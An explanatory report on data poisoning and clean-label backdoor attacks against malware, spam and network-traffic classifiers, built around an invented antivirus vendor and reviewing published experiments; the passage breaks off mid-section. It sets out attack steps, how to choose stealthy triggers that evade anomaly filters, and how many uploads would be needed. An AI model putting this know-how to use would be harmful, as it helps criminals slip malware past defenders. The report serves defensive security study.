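# Poisoning and insider threats to security classifiers trained on confidential data

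## What is a security classifier, and how does data reach it?

A security classifier is a trained model whose output determines whether a computer system treats an input as malicious or harmless. The input may be a program, an email, a network connection or a request to an online service. Harang and Rudd (2020), in *SOREL-20M*, described machine learning as already fairly widespread in detecting malware, which is software written to do harm. They also noted that most such models are trained on private data. Some of this data is kept private for defensive reasons, but much of it is private because harmless programs are other people's intellectual property and customers' files can hold personal information.

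The running example is an invented antivirus vendor that trains one classifier for Windows programs on 20 million files and retrains it every month. Of these files, 8 million (40%) come from a public file-scanning feed, 11 million (55%) from customers' computers, and 1 million (5%) from a collection that the vendor's analysts have vetted by hand. The shares are made up, but the scale is typical. Harang and Rudd's research dataset has nearly 20 million files, and they estimate that commercial training sets contain tens to hundreds of millions.

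### Collection

The public feed comes from a service such as VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a file and see which of about 70 antivirus products flag it. Security companies acquire the uploaded files and their scan results. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the typical start of a malware-classifier pipeline and notes that the people uploading include attackers. Vendors accept this risk because they need a wide variety of files, especially harmless ones such as custom programs, old versions and the output of different compilers. Malware developers often upload early versions of their work, read the results and revise until nothing detects it, according to earlier research cited in *Trident* (2026).

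Customers supply the larger share of the data. An antivirus product sends its vendor reports, called telemetry, on the files it finds on each machine. Over one month, *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (2022) counted 39.8 million samples in the VirusTotal feed and 686.5 million in one vendor's telemetry, 17 times as many. It also cites a finding that 94% of the files in such telemetry appear on only one device. Because most files are this rare, a vendor can't identify a planted file by rarity alone.

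Telemetry may hold only a description of a file. In *Learning from Context* (2019), the vendor's records gave file paths, digital fingerprints and timestamps, and the researchers downloaded whatever matching files they could find on aggregation services, so a dataset built from customer records can still get its files from public sources. Other products send the file itself. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) reports that the company received a copy of a new malicious file less than a minute after the first customer encountered it. Customers can also affect the data unintentionally. *Learning from Context* traced some odd records to customers who had downloaded folders of malware to test the product.

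### Labelling

Each training file needs a label, malicious or benign. VirusTotal reports only how many antivirus engines flagged a file, such as 34 of 72, as *MH-1M* (2025) explains, so whoever uses the data has to pick a cut-off. *MH-1M*, a collection of 1.34 million Android apps, recommends four detections. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) built *EMBER2024*, a public research set of 3.2 million files. They labelled a file malicious if five or more products with no known business ties to each other flagged it, labelled it benign if it had no detections, and discarded the rest. They also made sure that each apparently benign file had been scanned again at least 30 days after its first upload. They built a "challenge" set from 6,315 files that no product flagged at first but that enough products flagged later. Such a wait is a problem for a vendor that retrains monthly, because the newest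 malware is the most important to train on.

Antivirus engines make mistakes, and those mistakes can end up in training data. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) describes a case involving the game platform Roblox. Six of the 19 Roblox samples in the training set were labeled malware because more than five engines had flagged them, while none of the 29 in the test set was labeled malware. The model learned to associate the game with malware. The labels came from companies the researchers did not control, although no attacker was involved.

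Expert analysis is more reliable but far too slow. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) names labelling as the main obstacle to keeping a detector current, since neither manual reverse-engineering nor running every file in a sandbox (an isolated test machine) scales to the volume. Kaspersky's *Machine Learning for Malware Detection* describes a compromise for handling the hundreds of thousands of samples the company receives each day. Software groups similar files, and if some files in a group already have labels, other algorithms extend those labels to the unknown files. Human analysts mostly see the groups with no labelled files. This saves a lot of labour, but a wrong label could presumably spread through a group the same way as a right one.

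### Features, training and the threshold

Most of these classifiers work on a fixed list of numbers, called features, that a program extracts from each file. The format that Joyce and colleagues use has 2,568 numbers for a Windows program, covering properties such as file size, how often each byte value occurs, text strings, header fields and the digital signature. Whoever makes a file has a lot of control over these numbers.

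The training algorithm then fits a rule to the features and labels. A common choice is the gradient-boosted decision tree. The algorithm builds a small tree of yes-or-no tests, then adds another tree in each round to correct the remaining errors. Joyce and colleagues used 500 rounds. Together the trees give any new file a score, with higher scores for more suspicious files. Outsiders, meaning attackers with no more access than a customer or a member of the public, cannot directly change this stage. Severi and colleagues argue that security companies are risk-averse and either train in-house or rent hardware while keeping control of the software. Write access to the training code and the finished model is therefore limited to insiders, meaning people, contractors, compromised accounts or software agents with legitimate access.

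The vendor must still decide how high a score has to be before the product blocks a file. Two rates describe the effect of that threshold:

- false-positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives)
- recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless files that the classifier flags. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of malicious files that it catches. Raising the threshold tends to lower both.

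Harmless files are so much more common than malicious ones that even a small false-positive rate can swamp the real detections with false alarms. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021) puts the ratio on a network at about 80 to 1. Joyce and colleagues' classifier had a recall of 94.48% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Given 80,000 harmless files and 1,000 malicious ones, it would catch about 945 malicious files at those rates and raise 800 false alarms, so nearly half of its alarms would be wrong. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% the false alarms fall to 80, and at 0.001% to fewer than one. Nguyen and colleagues report that the desired rate for production systems is 0.1% at most, and preferably 0.001% or less. Lowering the false-positive rate also lowers recall. At 0.001%, on the SOREL-20M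 files, they expected 69% recall from earlier methods and got 80% from their best method.

In *Deep Neural Network Based Malware Detection Using Two Dimensional Binary Program Features*, Saxe and Berlin (2015) calculated that a false positive rate of 0.1% meant about five false alarms a day for every 1,000 machines, because each of their customers' computers ran about five previously unseen programs a day. A company with 100,000 machines would have to clear 500 a day. Some false alarms do damage, as when a product removes a driver that the operating system needs. Kaspersky warns that even one false positive in a million can have serious consequences. Raising the detection threshold can't fix every false positive. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) describes 58 harmless files, most of them from two widely used financial tools, that a production detector kept flagging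 through several versions. A threshold high enough to clear them would have let almost everything else through.

This strictness makes evasion somewhat easier, because a file can be scored as almost certainly malicious and still fall below a threshold set for one false alarm in 100,000.

A vendor sets the threshold using a validation set, a batch of labelled files kept apart from the training data. Nguyen and colleagues found that earlier malware research had typically used the final test files instead, which can badly misstate recall. Harang and Rudd split their files by date into 12.7 million for training, 2.5 million for validation and 4.2 million for testing. Anyone who can write to the validation set, or to the threshold itself, can change which files the product lets through without altering the training data.

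### Release and retraining

Some models run on the customer's machine as part of the product, while others stay on the vendor's servers. Microsoft described using both in 2018. Small models on the computer made a first judgement, then about 30 larger ones in the cloud examined a description of the file. Reputation data and allow-lists (lists of things to let through) also fed into the final verdict. Microsoft observed that attackers can test a local model as much as they like without its knowledge, but to test the cloud models they must contact its servers, where it can respond. Anyone willing to take the product apart can in effect read a model on the customer's machine.

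Release is also a powerful point of write access. Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters web traffic, runs a classifier that scores how likely each request is to come from a bot (Cloudflare, 2025). A database query regenerated the model's feature file every five minutes, and the company's systems pushed it to the whole network. On 18 November 2025, an internal change to database permissions filled that file with duplicate entries. The file normally held about 60 features, and the duplicates pushed it past a limit of 200, which crashed the traffic-handling software. On an older version of the software, the classifier gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have blocked many real visitors. The permissions change was not malicious, but it disabled the classifier worldwide within minutes. Cloudflare then resolved to check its own generated files as strictly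 as it checks files from users.

The cycle then repeats because malware changes. Over time, the files a model classifies become less like the ones it was trained on, which researchers call concept drift. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compared three retraining schedules across 400 experiments. Models retrained only when a statistical test detected drift were much more accurate than models that were never retrained, and slightly less accurate than models retrained at regular intervals. The urgency of retraining varies. Joyce and colleagues' classifier performed well on files from the 12 weeks after its training period, but less well on malware families it had never seen. Microsoft says it trains models daily and uses an engineering pipeline to load them into its cloud service.

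A vendor can retrain from scratch on all its data or continue training the old model on new files. Either choice would carry old tampering forward for the invented vendor, because a planted file that stays in the archive is used every time the vendor retrains from scratch, and an old model that is trained further keeps at least some of what it learned before.

Spam filters go through the same stages, but they use messages instead of files, and their labels include users' "junk" reports. Network monitors also go through these stages, using records of connections. The filters that companies place around language models to stop dangerous requests and answers go through them too.

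### The vocabulary of attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks partly by the stage at which they happen. *Data poisoning* changes what a model learns by adding or altering examples in its training data. *Evasion* changes an input so that a trained model misclassifies it, without changing the model itself.

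A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a particular pattern, called the *trigger*. An attacker might teach the example vendor's classifier to treat any file with a certain combination of features as harmless, then build that combination into later malware. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes backdoor poisoning from indiscriminate poisoning, which raises the model's errors in general, and from targeted poisoning, which makes the model misjudge specific inputs that carry no trigger.

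In *clean-label poisoning*, every example the attacker plants has the correct label. This suits an outsider, who can upload a harmless program but can't control how 70 antivirus engines will label it.

The remaining terms describe what the attacker knows. A *white-box* attacker has full knowledge of the model's internals, a *gray-box* attacker has partial knowledge, and a *black-box* attacker sees at most the model's outputs. These definitions vary between papers. Cinà and colleagues count an attack as black-box even when the attacker trains a stand-in model on similar data, while Vassilev and colleagues list access to similar data among the usual gray-box assumptions.

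### Read access and write access

None of those three terms describes what the attacker can change. Vassilev and colleagues treat knowledge and capability as separate dimensions. Ordinary computer security makes a similar distinction between confidentiality, which concerns who can read something, and integrity, which concerns who can write to it. A locked suggestion box keeps its notes confidential, even though anyone passing can add one.

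Keeping training data secret offers some protection against poisoning. In *AI under Attack*, a 2019 Kaspersky paper, Chistyakov and Andreev argue that an attacker who doesn't know the training samples will find it harder to craft files that disrupt the model. But secrecy doesn't stop the attacker from submitting files through the upload page. Chistyakov and Andreev also say that Kaspersky checks labelled files from outside feeds against its own databases, which is a control on what enters the training data.

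For the invented vendor, access looks like this:

| Stage | What outsiders can write | What outsiders can read | Insiders who can write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public feed (8 million files) | Any file they upload | The feed, if they subscribe, but not the vendor's selection | Staff who run the collection software |
| Customer files (11 million) | Files on machines that run the product | Only their own files | Staff who run the collection software |
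| Vetted files (1 million) | Nothing directly | Nothing | Analysts |
| Labelling | Nothing directly, though their files affect how engines react | Public scan results | Analysts and owners of the labelling rules |
| Features and training | Feature values in their own files | Feature code, if it ships in the product | Machine-learning engineers and build accounts |
| Threshold | Nothing | Rough estimates from testing the product | Release engineers |
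| Release | Nothing | The local model; only verdicts from a cloud model | Release engineers and deployment accounts |

Outsiders can write to the channels that supply 95% of this training set, but they can't read the set itself. The 95% is an upper limit on exposure, and any single attacker controls far less. The more useful measure is the *poisoning rate*, the share of training examples that the attacker planted or altered. To reach even 0.1%, an attacker would need to get 20,000 files through collection, sampling and labelling and into the month's training run.

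## If the training data is secret, who can still change it?

Even if no outsider can read an antivirus vendor's training data, attackers still write some of it, because the classifier has to learn from real malware. The risk depends on how much data any one outsider can add, and how well they can tailor those samples to cause a particular error without seeing the rest.

By contrast, *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) argues that research on poisoning large language models assumes attackers have too much access, because developers keep their data away from ordinary users, clean what they take from the web and supervise the people who write the rest. That description fits the example vendor's 1 million vetted files quite well but fits the other 19 million badly, since a vendor that excluded strangers' files would miss new malware. The argument is disputed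 even for language models. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), attackers can alter parts of very large public datasets without any access to the model.

### The channels

The easiest way to get files into secret training data is to upload them to a public scanning service. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, anyone can automate their uploads. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* counted about a million new files a day in the feed at the end of 2021, so a few extra uploads wouldn't stand out. Dataset builders may later collect those uploads, as *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) points out.

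Anyone who can install a security product can add to the telemetry its vendor collects. According to Microsoft's documentation, Defender antivirus by default sends the company suspicious files of types that rarely contain personal data, such as programs, without asking the user. Microsoft says it uses these files to decide whether they are malicious and doesn't mention training, but a vendor could easily use the same files for both.

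User reports are different because they let an outsider supply labels as well as examples. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, 2007) describes how Google used clicks on Gmail's "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons to help score each sender's reputation and learn new filtering rules. Labels were scarce because many users rarely clicked either button, and spammers were already using programs to create thousands of accounts. An organised group could presumably have had far more influence than its size suggested.

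*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". The spammers didn't need to see Gmail's training data to try this. Bursztein gives no figure for how much the attempts changed the filter, so they are good evidence that attackers use false reports to poison filters, but weak evidence that the method works.

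Some filters learn from live traffic, so outsiders can change the training data by sending messages. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who supplied 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a spam filter of this kind, useless. A second attack stopped victims from receiving particular legitimate emails. It is far easier to supply 1% of an office's mail than 1% of Gmail's.

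The last two channels are purchased datasets and pretrained models. A supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier's systems, can tamper with either. A pretrained model is one that someone else has trained and the buyer adapts to a new task. Cinà and colleagues treat such models as a separate entry point because the tampering can arrive inside the model even when all of the buyer's own data is clean. The example vendor trains its decision trees from scratch, so only purchased data could affect it.

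### How many companies train on outside data?

The best figures come from *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), an April to July 2023 survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of these, 71.6% said outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6% said it was public.

Among participants who described their training data as inaccessible, 47.1% used no data from public sources, 19.8% took between 1% and 15% of their data from public sources, 12.4% took between a quarter and three-quarters, and 10% took more than three-quarters. So at least 42% of this group got some of their data from places that strangers might be able to write to. Almost half of all participants (48.1%) also said that they adapted models from third parties.

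Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with the poisoning attacks that Cinà and colleagues had reviewed. In 13 of 16 papers on poisoning, the attacker altered 10–30% of the training data, and in the other three the attacker altered more. In 20 of 32 papers on backdoors, the attacker altered 10–30%, and in the other 12 the attacker altered less. But fewer than 10.7% of the participants took 10–30% of their data from public sources. Most took either very little or a great deal, so Grosse and colleagues concluded that many papers study a situation that is rare in practice.

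The gap is probably wider than that comparison suggests, because an attacker is only one of many contributors to a public source. Ten percent of the example vendor's training set is 2 million files. If they all came through the public feed, they would make up a quarter of the 8 million files that the vendor takes from it. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* counted 39.8 million samples in a month's feed. If the vendor picks at random from a feed of that size, the attacker would have to upload about 13.3 million more samples to make up a quarter of it. That is over 400,000 a day, and someone would notice because the service normally receives about a million new files a day. This vendor therefore doesn't need to worry much about an attack that needs 10% of the data, but it might need to worry about one that needs 0.1%.

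The survey has limits that matter here:

- Only 13.7% of the participants' companies, or about 37, were in cybersecurity, and Grosse and colleagues don't report their answers separately.
- The participants described their own companies and could only report the channels they knew about. Grosse and colleagues accept that the real exposure may be higher.
- The questionnaire put a company's clients in the same category as its employees. An antivirus vendor could truthfully answer that no third party had access, even if customers' computers supplied most of its files.
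- Nobody asked what checks the companies ran on public data before using it.

Companies with more mature AI programmes tended to use less public data, but the correlation was weak (−0.24). It may not hold for antivirus vendors, which have to collect malware from outside sources.

Newer surveys don't fill the gap. In a 2025 poll of 3,000 British and American security leaders, 26% said their organisations had suffered data poisoning, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks*. That figure counts reported incidents and doesn't show who had access to the data. ISMS.online, which commissioned the poll, sells a compliance platform, according to Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025). The figure also looks high beside an earlier study of 139 practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry*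 (2022). In that study, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues found some real cases of poisoning but judged attacks on machine learning to be less common than ordinary security incidents. *SoK: The Anatomy of Healthcare AI Security and Privacy Research* (2024) is more relevant because it covers how feasible people think it is for attackers to gain various capabilities, but its 106 participants all work in American healthcare.

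### What secrecy takes away

A training set can be secret while the features or the algorithm are well known. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report: When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, proposed a way to keep these things apart. Their FAIL framework describes an attacker under four headings:

- **Features:** which of the measured properties the attacker knows.
- **Algorithm:** what the attacker knows about the learning method and its settings.
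- **Instances:** which labelled training examples the attacker has.
- **Leverage:** which features the attacker can change.

The first three concern read access, and leverage concerns write access. The number of examples the attacker can plant is a separate limit, which Suciu and colleagues call a budget.

The framework was tested on a copy of Drebin, a detector for malicious Android apps, using a dataset of 123,453 apps with 545,333 possible features. In each of 1,717 attacks, the attacker wanted the detector to pass one particular malicious app. The attacker added a few of that app's features to harmless apps so that the detector would learn to associate those features with harmless software. The attacker could plant at most 425 altered apps, about 0.5% of the training set, and had to plan the attack on a stand-in model built from whatever they knew.

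| What the attacker had | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Full knowledge, and every feature changeable | 50% |
| 60% of the features known | 12% |
| 20% of the features known | 3% |
| A different learning algorithm | 33% |
| The right type of model with the wrong settings | 35% |
| A tenth of the training set | 27% |
| None of the training set, but similar apps instead | 21–29% |
| Full knowledge, but only about 40% of the features changeable | 32% |

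Hiding the training set therefore cut the success rate roughly in half. Substitute data recovered some of the loss. The attacker succeeded 21% of the time with 8,514 similar apps and 29% of the time with 43,865. The larger collection was slightly more useful than a tenth of the real training set. Cinà and colleagues found that, in the research literature, most poisoning attacks without inside knowledge rely on a stand-in model trained on substitute data.

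These substitutes were unusually good, though, because they came from the same pool of apps as the real training set. How closely a real attacker could match the training data depends on its source. An attacker who pays for a subscription to the example vendor's public feed can download the same files that the vendor chooses from. The customers' files have no comparable source. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* compared a year of the feed with one vendor's telemetry and found that only 1.2–1.8% of the malicious files in the feed also turned up on customers' machines. The lists of the ten most common malware families in the two collections had no names in common. In a random sample of a million files that the vendor had detected but that were missing from the researchers' copy of the feed, 89.1% had never been on VirusTotal. Harmless files are probably even harder to match, since people avoid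 uploading private ones.

Hiding the features weakened the attack far more than hiding the examples did. It also misled the attacker. When the attacker knew 20% of the features, the stand-in model predicted that 79% of the attacks would work, but only 3% did. Here again, attackers can recover some of the hidden information from public resources. Joyce and colleagues' public feature format is an obvious guess for any Windows classifier, and if the feature code ships inside the product, an attacker can extract it. A vendor can still keep some features on its own servers, such as a file's reputation among its customers.

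Keeping the algorithm secret helped less, because the attacker still succeeded about a third of the time after guessing the wrong one. Attackers also have only a few popular algorithms to guess from.

Leverage doesn't depend on secrecy, and a second experiment shows how much it matters. Suciu and colleagues attacked a system that uses Twitter posts and public databases of software flaws to predict which flaws criminals will exploit. The attacker knew everything about the model but could only post tweets, not add or edit database entries. Only 6% of these attacks worked. This attacker did worse than the one on Drebin who had seen none of the training data, although the two systems are too different for a strict comparison.

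The percentages don't apply directly to the example vendor, because Drebin uses a simple linear model and the vendor uses decision trees. In another experiment, on a small neural network that sorts images, the attack worked 70% of the time with full knowledge and between 62% and 78% of the time under every restriction, so secrecy gave almost no protection.

### The example vendor's three sources

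The public feed is the most exposed of the vendor's three sources, even though it supplies fewer files than the customers do. If the vendor picks its 8 million feed files at random from 39.8 million, an attacker would have to upload about 100,000 files in a month, or some 3,300 a day, to get 20,000 into the training set (0.1% of the total). A script with many accounts could do this. A real vendor wouldn't pick at random, and its selection criteria could make the attack easier or harder. The attacker can also study the rest of the feed to get a fair idea of what their files will be competing with.

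Customers' files come second. If the vendor picks its 11 million at random from a month's telemetry on 686.5 million files, as in *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal*, an attacker would need to put about 1.25 million files on customers' machines to get 20,000 into the training set, over twelve times as many as in the feed. Saxe and Berlin's customers ran about five unfamiliar programs a day on each computer, so the attacker would need more than 8,000 computers to report the files without looking odd. A criminal who controls a large network of hijacked computers might have that many. The attacker would still know little about the other files from customers, and would have to plan the attack using a poor substitute for them.

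The vetted collection is the least exposed, but if the analysts take some of its files from the public feed, an attacker's file can still get in by passing a human inspection. The vendor would then trust that file more than almost anything else in the training set.

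## Can an outsider plant a backdoor with correctly labelled files?

Antivirus engines label whatever an outsider uploads, so a clean-label backdoor relies on planting files that really are harmless. In experiments, such backdoors have hidden anywhere from almost none to almost all of the attacker's malware. The result seems to depend largely on how well the attacker chooses the trigger and the files that carry it.

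The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker picks a trigger, a combination of feature values that they can build into both harmless programs and malware.
2. They add it to many harmless programs and upload them. The engines find nothing wrong, so the files enter the feed with a benign label.
3. The vendor retrains, and the classifier learns to treat the trigger as a sign of a harmless file.
4. The attacker builds the trigger into new malware, and the classifier lets it through.

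Retraining may not teach the classifier to associate the trigger with harmless files. A classifier that already recognises a program as harmless is unlikely to learn much from a trigger inside it. The example vendor's decision trees learn by correcting earlier errors, and an obviously harmless file leaves almost none to correct. A harmless file that looks like malware is more useful to the attacker. The classifier would score it as suspicious despite its benign label, and could easily correct that error by learning to treat the trigger as a sign that a file is harmless.

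The labels seem to stay correct after the tampering. Severi and colleagues tried to add triggers to 100 harmless Windows programs and 100 malicious ones, then ran the results in a sandbox. A quarter of the harmless programs couldn't take the trigger designed for a tree-based classifier, mostly because they were already too large, but every one that could was still judged benign. Of the 100 malicious programs, 47 took the trigger and still behaved maliciously. An attacker who writes their own malware could presumably get a higher success rate.

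### How an attacker chooses the trigger

The attacker wants features that have a strong influence on the classifier. Severi and colleagues find them with SHAP values, which divide a model's score for one file among the file's features. The score is a log-odds, which converts directly to a probability:

log-odds that the file is malicious = base value + sum of the SHAP values of its features

A positive SHAP value pushes the file towards "malicious" and a negative one towards "benign". Suppose the base value is −0.5, and a file gets +1.2 for lacking a signature, +0.7 for its build date and −0.4 for its size. The total is 1.0, which means a 73% probability of malware. Summing the absolute values of a feature's SHAP values over many files shows how much the classifier relies on it overall, while summing the signed values shows which way it usually pushes.

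The method doesn't depend on the type of classifier, and an attacker can calculate SHAP values on a stand-in model. But the attacker must know which features the classifier uses, and Severi and colleagues assume this throughout. In an experiment by Suciu and colleagues, hiding most of the features cut the success rate from 50% to 3%, which suggests that this assumption matters a great deal.

After choosing the features, the attacker must choose their values, and values that make the backdoor stronger can also make the planted files easier to find. Suppose an attacker plants 10,000 harmless files in a sparse region of the data, giving them a combination of values that no other file has. Every training file with that combination is then benign, so the classifier needs only a few yes-or-no tests to learn the false rule that any file with it is benign. But the planted files are easier to find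 because they resemble each other and no other files.

The attacker can instead choose a dense region, where the combination is already common among harmless files. If 100,000 harmless files and 10,000 malicious ones have it, the planted files raise the harmless share only from 91% to 92%, but the classifier already tended to label such files harmless. Severi and colleagues build these triggers one feature at a time, keeping only combinations that occur together in real harmless programs. An anomaly filter that removed all 6,000 files planted in a sparse region removed only 204 of 6,000 planted in a dense one.

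### How success falls as the attacker loses knowledge and control

Severi and colleagues ran their main tests on EMBER, a public dataset with 600,000 labelled Windows programs for training, half of them malicious. They defined five types of attacker. The *unrestricted* attacker knows everything and can change any feature. The *data-limited* attacker has only part of the training data. The *transfer* attacker has no access to the model and uses a stand-in, while the *black-box* attacker can only query the model. The *constrained* attacker can change only the 17 of 2,351 features that a tool can safely alter in a working program. The researchers then combined some of these limits.

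The results below are for a tree-based classifier at a poisoning rate of 1%, or 6,000 files. Success is the share of triggered malware that the poisoned classifier missed, counting only malware that a clean classifier caught.

| Attacker | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 97% |
| Data-limited, with a fifth of the training data | About 4 points below full data |
| Transfer, using a neural network as the stand-in | 82% |
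| Constrained and black-box | 55% |
| Constrained, with a stand-in and a fifth of the data | 11% |

The attacker's success rate barely fell without access to most of the data, which fits Suciu and colleagues' finding that similar data can partly replace confidential data. It fell much more when the attacker lost control of the features. The last attacker also used the stealthier, dense type of trigger, so lost knowledge doesn't explain the whole fall to 11%. At a poisoning rate of 4%, that attacker's success rate rose to about 40%.

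The 55% figure is uncertain. In another set of runs at the same rate, constrained attackers succeeded 41–44% of the time with sparse triggers and 17% with dense ones. A well-informed attacker who has to produce working files could probably hide about half of their malware if they ignored stealth, and far less if they tried to be stealthy.

An unrestricted attacker also succeeded with a smaller share of planted files. At 0.25%, or 1,500 files, the best eight-feature trigger hid 69% of the malware. A neural network was harder to backdoor, and the size of the trigger mattered more than the number of files. With 1% of the files planted, success rose from 63% with 16 features to 98% with 128. None of these attacks changed the classifier's ordinary accuracy much, so a vendor that checked only its usual test results would have no reason to suspect an attack.

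The method also worked on PDF files and Android apps. On a set of 10,000 PDFs, a constrained attacker who poisoned 1.5% of the training data reduced detection of triggered malware to 21% on average, although results varied widely at lower poisoning rates. On Drebin, the Android dataset that Suciu and colleagues also used, poisoning 2% of the training data reduced detection to 43%. The attacker in the Drebin test could only add entries to an app's list of permissions and hardware requirements, and planned the attack using a stand-in model.

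For the example vendor, 1% of the training set is 200,000 files. If the vendor selects training files at random from the feed, the attacker would have to upload about a million files in a month, or about 34,000 a day. That is about 3% of the feed's normal traffic, so the operation would be large but perhaps not obvious. The vendor's strict threshold would probably help the attacker, as it does with evasion. Severi and colleagues' clean tree classifier had a looser threshold, with a false-positive rate of about 1%.

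### Hiding only the attacker's own malware

A backdoor that works for any malware gives defenders more chances to notice it. Two groups of researchers have tried narrower ones.

In *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (2020), Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues tried to hide one chosen malicious file at a time. They picked the harmless programs most similar to it, then added the same inert sections to those programs and to the malware. They ran 23,400 of these tests on EMBER, using 100 files from each of 234 malware families.

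| Detection rate for the chosen malware | Poisoning rate needed, tree classifier | Poisoning rate needed, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 6.3% | 5.2% |
| 0% | 8.7% | 7.5% |

According to the paper's summary, detection fell from 99.23% to 0%. The 0% is well supported, but the 99.23% is doubtful, because in the results it is the rate at which a proposed defence detected a different attack, one aimed at whole malware families. The two classifiers' normal accuracy was 97.87% and 95.72%. Overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point at the highest poisoning rates. In a test on several real samples of the WannaCry ransomware, the classifier missed the versions containing the trigger at a poisoning rate of 8%.

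The number of files is the main obstacle. Shapira and colleagues say complete success would take a few million files and suggest uploading them through a large network of hijacked computers. For the example vendor, 8.7% of the data is 1.74 million files. This would take roughly 370,000 uploads a day, which is too many to go unnoticed, as with an attack that needs 10% of the data.

Shapira and colleagues' other, more worrying suggestion is that an attacker could hide the trigger in a contribution to a popular open-source library. Other people would then build the trigger into their programs and upload them. The attacker would no longer choose which programs carry the trigger, and the attack was weaker when programs were chosen at random. Shapira and colleagues didn't test whether a library's maintainers would accept such a contribution.

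The attack in *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) needed far fewer files. Its attacker wants to protect only one family of Android malware. Programs by the same author tend to share features, so the attacker designs a trigger that completes the family's pattern of features, like the last piece of a jigsaw. To find it, the attacker repeatedly adjusts the trigger and retrains a poisoned copy of the classifier on their own machine. Each round favours triggers that hide the chosen family, leave other malware detectable, keep harmless apps classified as harmless and change few features.

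Yang and colleagues used a dataset of 149,534 apps, two-thirds of them for training. When they poisoned 0.1% of the training apps, or about 100 harmless apps, the attack hid 74–98% of the triggered malware in the ten families they tried. The same triggers also hid 9–66% of other malware, and the backdoor was least selective for families that closely resembled the rest.

Yang and colleagues also weakened the attacker in several ways, using three of the families:

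- With a tenth of the training data, success ranged from 49% to 95%. With a fifth, it ranged from 78% to 93%.
- With a stand-in of the wrong size, it stayed at 90% or higher.
- When the training set included older, correctly labelled malware from the same family, it was at least 88%.
- With triggers built from pieces of real app code, it was 79–93%.

The last result matters most because many attacks work only on lists of numbers. This attack remained strong even though inserting real code often changes other features, and the researchers could find suitable code for only 2,171 of the 10,000 features.

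The selective design also made the backdoor harder to detect. One detector scored 0.919 against the stealthiest version of Severi and colleagues' attack, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The same detector scored between 0.52 and 0.55 against Jigsaw Puzzle.

This is the strongest evidence that a small number of correctly labelled files can be enough to plant a backdoor, but Yang and colleagues made the attack easier by splitting their apps at random. The training and test files therefore came from the same period, whereas a real attacker has to hide malware released after training. The classifier was also a neural network for Android apps, not a tree-based one for Windows programs. It's unclear whether an attack on a classifier trained on 20 million files would need about 100 planted files or 0.1% of the total, which is 20,000.

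### Network traffic

Classifiers that monitor network traffic are trained on summaries of many connections rather than on single files. In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) attacked classifiers that count things such as packets, bytes and connections for each machine over 30 seconds. The attacker can add connections but can't edit or delete anyone's traffic. The trigger is therefore a short run of connections that brings a few influential counts to chosen values.

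The main test used traffic from a university network that included a botnet, a group of hijacked computers under one criminal's control. Against a tree-based classifier, the attack hid up to 70% of the botnet examples at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, and 95% at 1%. A neural network was generally harder to attack, and a second one, which learned its own features from blocks of 100 connections, was harder still. Against that second network, the attack's success rate was 6.6% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 63% at 10%. This again suggests that the attacker depends on knowing the features.

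The attacker did not need to query the victim's classifier. They could train a simple decision tree on their own data, see which features it relied on, and do about as well as with SHAP values from the real classifier. Without the queries, the attack takes less effort and is harder to detect.

Two assumptions limit how far these numbers apply to outsiders. First, the attacker's own data was 15% of a recording from the same network, which few outsiders would have. Second, the attack took its trigger from the botnet's own traffic and inserted it into traffic labelled benign, so in practice whoever labels the data would have to keep labelling that mixture benign. A benign label is less certain here than for a harmless program that antivirus engines have already scanned.

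### Why did 420 experiments mostly fail?

Hamish Burke of Victoria University of Wellington found these backdoors less effective in 420 experiments with different triggers, poisoning rates and types of classifier, reported in *Resilient by Design* (2025). Attack success was generally below 4%, according to the project's code repository, *Malware Classifier Backdoor Attacks and Defenses*, published under the name Slaymish. Tree-based classifiers resisted better than neural networks, and simple defences reduced success further.

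Two studies from late 2026 help explain the gap. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) repeated Severi and colleagues' methods on the 2018 version of EMBER and on 64-bit Windows programs from EMBER2024. They used tree-based classifiers, a poisoning rate of 1% and only 17 to 19 features that an attacker could plausibly change. They also compared harmless files chosen at random with ones chosen because they resembled malware.

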